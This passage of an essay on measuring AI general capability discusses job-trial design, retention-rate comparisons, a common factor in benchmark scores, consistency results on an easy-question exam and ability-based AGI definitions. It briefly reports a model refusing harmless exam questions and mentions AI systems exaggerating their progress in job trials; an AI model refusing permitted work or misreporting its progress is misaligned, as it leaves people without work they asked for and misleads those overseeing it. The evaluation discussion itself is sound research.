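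The rules for leaving out placements matter just as much. Suppose employers kept 158 of the 198 humans and dismissed 20, and the other 20 quit for better jobs. If quitting counts as not being kept, the human rate is 80 percent, and an AI system that 152 of 198 employers keep just passes. If the tester leaves out the people who quit, the human rate rises to 89 percent and the same system falls 12 points short of it. I think leaving them out is fairer in a test of ability, because an AI system can't be offered a better job.

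Other exclusions could help the AI system. Perhaps 15 of the 46 employers who let it go gave no reason except that they had discovered it was software. Excluding those 15 raises its pass rate from 77 to 83 percent. They are plainly failures in Mann's version, but a test of ability could reasonably exclude them. The tester also needs rules for firms that close during the trial and for days when the developer's servers are down.

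A developer could also run five trials and publish only the best one. A public register that lists every trial before it begins would expose this, if outsiders can see which trials never reported a result. The register should also record in advance when each trial will stop, because a tester who checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look good will pass too many systems.

### Adding a performance standard

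Even a well-run comparison of retention rates can't show whether the work was good, since employers may keep both bookkeepers while both do the accounts badly. The tester can fix this by also requiring the AI system to pass a test of work quality, using the outside accountants' checks and blind ratings described earlier.

The same method works for a score. If the margin is a quarter of a standard deviation, the tester again needs about 198 placements in each group. But if the results are independent, a good system with an 80 percent chance of passing each test has a 64 percent chance of passing both. About 275 placements in each group would raise the chance of passing both to 81 percent.

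A comparison with humans is not enough if the humans do the job badly, so the standard should also include a fixed limit, such as no more than one wrong entry in 200. It should cover duties where mistakes are expensive separately, because one botched tax return barely changes an average that includes thousands of correct invoices.

With both results, the tester can recognise a cheap system that employers keep despite its errors and an accurate one that they let go. In the second case, the tester has to ask the employer why. The system may have annoyed customers or failed to ask about something important, problems that accountants who see only the books would miss. Or the firm may have lost its largest client and no longer needed a bookkeeper.

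## Whether passing many jobs shows general capability

Suppose an AI system passes trials in 30 jobs, including bookkeeping, with accurate work and satisfied employers each time. If the tester drew the jobs at random, weighted by wages, the earlier rule for records with no failures (3/*n*) gives 95 percent confidence that the jobs the system would fail account for no more than about 10 percent of wages. This follows from the sampling and needs no theory of intelligence.

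Passing tests for 30 jobs, on its own, supports conclusions only about jobs on the list the tester drew from. General capability includes new tasks, such as jobs that don't exist yet. To conclude anything about those, the tester needs a reason to think that whatever got the system through the 30 jobs would also help with a different one, as psychologists have for people.

### The common factor in people

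In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, influences all the scores.

If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the best single summary of the scores accounts for this share of the differences between people:

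share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of .45, the share is 5.05 / 10, or about 50 percent. Real sets of tests usually give 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He also cites a study in which the common factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated above .95, so the choice of tests hardly matters.

The factor also predicts performance in most jobs, though less well. The average validity of mental ability tests is somewhere from .30 to the low .40s, so a good score is a modest reason to expect good work in almost any job.

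Abilities that employers take for granted in people, such as counting the cups on a table, barely affect these correlations, because a correlation reflects only differences between people and nearly everyone has those abilities.

Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. It may be a single capacity, or scores may correlate because each test draws on many small processes, some of which other tests also use. An employer choosing between people can ignore this dispute, since the correlations are the same either way. The dispute matters more for AI, because a developer may be able to improve one ability without improving the rest.

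### The common factor in AI models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis using AI models instead of people and benchmarks instead of mental tests. Three papers found a common factor stronger than the one in humans: *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker one, based on the varied benchmarks that make up Epoch's own index.

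| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are settings of the same model) | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | 39 in the index, older ones excluded | About 50% |

The number of factors found depends on the tests and on the rule for counting factors. A 2023 analysis of 29 models found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and a later analysis of 60 models found eight. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that even the three factors correlated with each other. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that are not diverse enough.

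The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the common factor. It combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Few models have taken every benchmark, so the method uses the models that took several to estimate each benchmark's difficulty, and gives more credit for success on harder ones. GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. Epoch AI found a median correlation of .79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and .68 between benchmarks of different types.

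Zhu's analysis comes closest to testing whether doing well at some kinds of work predicts doing well at others. Four of the 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu left out each of these four in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from their average on the other 11. The predictions accounted for 77 percent of the differences between models. The four did not form a separate factor, so a model's score on them mostly reflects how well it does on benchmarks in general.

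A tester could do the same with job trials by hiding the results for one job and predicting them from the others. But this would require trials of many different systems. Zhu's typical error was also nearly half a standard deviation, which is enough to put many borderline systems on the wrong side of a pass mark.

### Why a common factor does not make a model even

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill because both increase with age. Likewise, a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost all benchmarks, whether or not the abilities they measure are related. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the common factor.

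When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the first factor explained 59.6 percent of the variation that benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5 percent. The size of this drop is very uncertain and could be zero. Krakauer found that one dimension explained 92 percent of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent after models trained to reason at length arrived. The earlier period has eight models and the later one has four, so this is only a hint that newer models are becoming more specialised.

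Even a perfect correlation between test scores would not show that any one model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on an accounting exam, and 5, 10 and 15 on remembering a client's instructions a month later. The correlation is 1, and a single dimension explains all the differences between the models, but even the model that does best on the exam would forget most of the client's instructions.

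The common factor therefore helps a tester guess which of two models will be better at an untested job, but not whether either will be good enough. A gap like the one in this example is unlikely in people because of the abilities everyone shares. AI models can have such gaps, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that they make our predictions of how a system will do on its next task badly wrong.

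### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for such gaps with questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. They then wrote three variants of each, for example by changing the names or layout, which made 136 groups of four questions.

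Eighteen models each answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get a whole group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The table shows the results for the five most consistent models and for Claude Fable 5.2, which came ninth.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, maths and symbols | All 16 correct, vision |
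|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on single tries, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be consistent. Some drop is inevitable. If errors were random, a model that is right 97.8 percent of the time would get 16 in a row right only 70 percent of the time (.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because most of its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

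An employer could work around a fixed weakness after finding it, but finding it may be hard. Among the top 12 models, most groups of four questions that had any errors had them on only one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few errors. A tester who had tried only those three would have thought the models reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that a model with a very good average can still be hard to use if its users can't tell where it is unreliable.

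The exam does not show that people are more reliable than AI. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, a lower score than any model in the table, and nobody measured their consistency. At that rate, if errors were random, a person would have only a 21 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. The researchers also chose questions that models had gotten wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

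The exam's better evidence is that people and models do badly on different questions. People did best on the vision questions and worst on those about maths and symbols, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −.64. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. An AI bookkeeper might therefore get every calculation right and still misread a photographed receipt.

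The Remote Labor Index showed that even the length of a task can be a poor guide to whether a model will fail. A tester who wants to find gaps in a model's abilities should therefore choose jobs that differ in what they require, not only in how long they take people or how difficult people find them.

### A collection of specialists

Nilsson wanted a single system that people can teach. A developer could instead pass the tests for all 30 jobs with 30 separate programs and another that sends each task to the right program, but this collection would be useless for a thirty-first job.

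Requiring everything to run on one model would not settle whether the 31 programs are one system, because commercial AI systems already combine a model with tools and sometimes with other models. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that separating the model from the rest of the system is becoming impractical, and they recommend testing the whole system. By that standard, the 31 programs could count as one system.

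A better test would measure whether the system can learn a new job, which the collection cannot do. As in Ng's test, the developer should not know the job beforehand. The tester could give the finished system the same training a new employee gets and measure how long it takes to start doing acceptable work. Any work the developer does to adapt the system would count against the system. A system that passes 20 jobs this way provides better evidence of general capability than one that passes 50 after months of preparation for each.

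Today's leading models are hard to place between these extremes. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of the abilities. Passing 30 jobs is good evidence about the next one in the deep world, but weaker evidence in the contingent world, where the next job may be one that no developer has prepared for.

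Benchmark scores would look much the same whether skills improve together because they share an underlying ability or because developers train for all of them, but Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second explanation. After removing the factor common to the scores, it found a weaker pattern that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were better at long tasks with tools and worse at vision and advanced maths, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Claude Fable 5.2's results on Humanity's First Exam look similar, although it is at or near the top of several general rankings. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement carried over to everything else.

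Some researchers don't think breadth should be the goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are general, and want AI that can learn to exceed people at any important task. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random. These are good reasons not to expect one system to have mastered every job already. But the case for testing whether it can learn a new job is as strong as before, since the system that Goldfeder and colleagues want would have to do that too.

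### Jobs that change around the machine

Firms will reorganise work as AI improves, so a list of jobs from 2026 will gradually stop describing the economy. If office workers come to spend more of their time delegating to AI and checking its work, as Brand and Burnham expect, a system could pass the hiring tests for every job on the list and still be bad at the jobs that exist by then.

Keeping the same list of jobs makes scores comparable from year to year, and passing the test for a job that no longer exists is still evidence of ability. But developers can train for a fixed list, so the scores will tend to overstate what the system can do on other jobs. Updating the list can make scores understate progress, because firms will give people the work that machines do badly, and those tasks will make up more of the jobs on each new list. A system could then score 50 percent every year while becoming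 far more capable.

A tester could report scores on both the old and new job lists. If the old-list score rises while the new-list score stays flat, the system may be improving while people move to other work, or it may only be getting better at familiar jobs. Changing the work during a trial can help distinguish these explanations. For example, the firm could switch accounting software in the sixth week and see whether the system adapts as quickly as the human bookkeepers.

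### Failures that have nothing to do with intelligence

An employer can have good reason to turn down an AI for failures that don't show a lack of intelligence. An AI bookkeeper may fail because the bank gives logins only to people with identity documents, an AI lawyer may lack a licence, and an AI nurse cannot lift a patient.

The tester can repeat a failed trial with the obstacle removed, by having someone log in to the bank, sign the documents or do the lifting. This person should follow the system's instructions and add no judgement of their own. If the system then passes, the obstacle caused the first failure. If it still fails, the tester should look for a weakness in the system itself.

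Using a human helper works well for logins and signatures but less well for physical work. A nurse lifting a patient notices that the patient's skin is cold, and a helper who mentions this to the system has already contributed some judgement. The lack of a body can also hide a lack of ability. For example, a system that misjudges where objects are in a picture would not be a good warehouse worker even if it had arms.

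Refusals are also hard to score. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer some of the harmless questions in Humanity's First Exam, and Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, giving it a consistency score of 63.0 percent. Counting them as correct would have raised the score to 67.4 percent. A tester could publish both figures, just as Kan and colleagues publish two GDPx rankings.

### Definitions based on mental abilities

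Some researchers test the mental abilities they think jobs require, instead of inferring general capability from jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Each of ten broad abilities makes up 10 percent of the score. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

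GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for maths and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for vision, and zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are from October 2025, and later models would presumably do better. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with no long-term memory could still score 90 percent.

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also proposed ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social understanding and *metacognition* (knowing and managing one's own thinking). They would give unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each ability.

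Google DeepMind's 2023 "levels of AGI" compare AI with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised these levels for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

| Approach | What the system does | Human comparison | High standard |
|---|---|---|---|
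| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tasks for ten abilities | A well-educated adult | 100% on every ability |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unpublished tasks for ten abilities | Adults with at least secondary education | Beats 99% of people on every ability |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults | Beats all of them |
| Employment test | Whole jobs | People who do those jobs | Passes most jobs, weighted by wages |

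Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations. If the ten abilities were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would meet that standard (½¹⁰). If each pair correlated at .50, which is roughly what the common factor in human abilities implies, about one in 11 would. Most people who have jobs would therefore fall short, so a system could also fall short and still be employable.

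Ability tests can reveal weaknesses that a job trial misses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by letting it reread enormous amounts of text. A bookkeeping system that rereads its notes every morning might satisfy an employer for three months, but an ability test would still expose the missing memory, which could matter in a job with too much history to reread. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco store, lost track of its own attendance policy in a similar way.

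Job trials show whether a system can combine its abilities. A system might reason well and understand people in separate tests, yet fail to notice that a customer's angry email is about a mistake in the accounts. Trials also reveal habits such as exaggerating progress, which depend on a system's tendencies as well as its abilities. Burnell and colleagues say that ability tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do, and that researchers still need to show how each ability relates to real performance.

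Job trials could provide some of that evidence. A tester could choose two bookkeeping jobs, one in which everything important is in the ledger and another that depends on remembering conversations with clients. If a system that scores zero for long-term memory does equally well in both, the notes it keeps are making up for the weakness, at least in bookkeeping. If it fails only the second, its memory score predicted the failure, and the tester has reason to expect trouble in other jobs that depend on memory.
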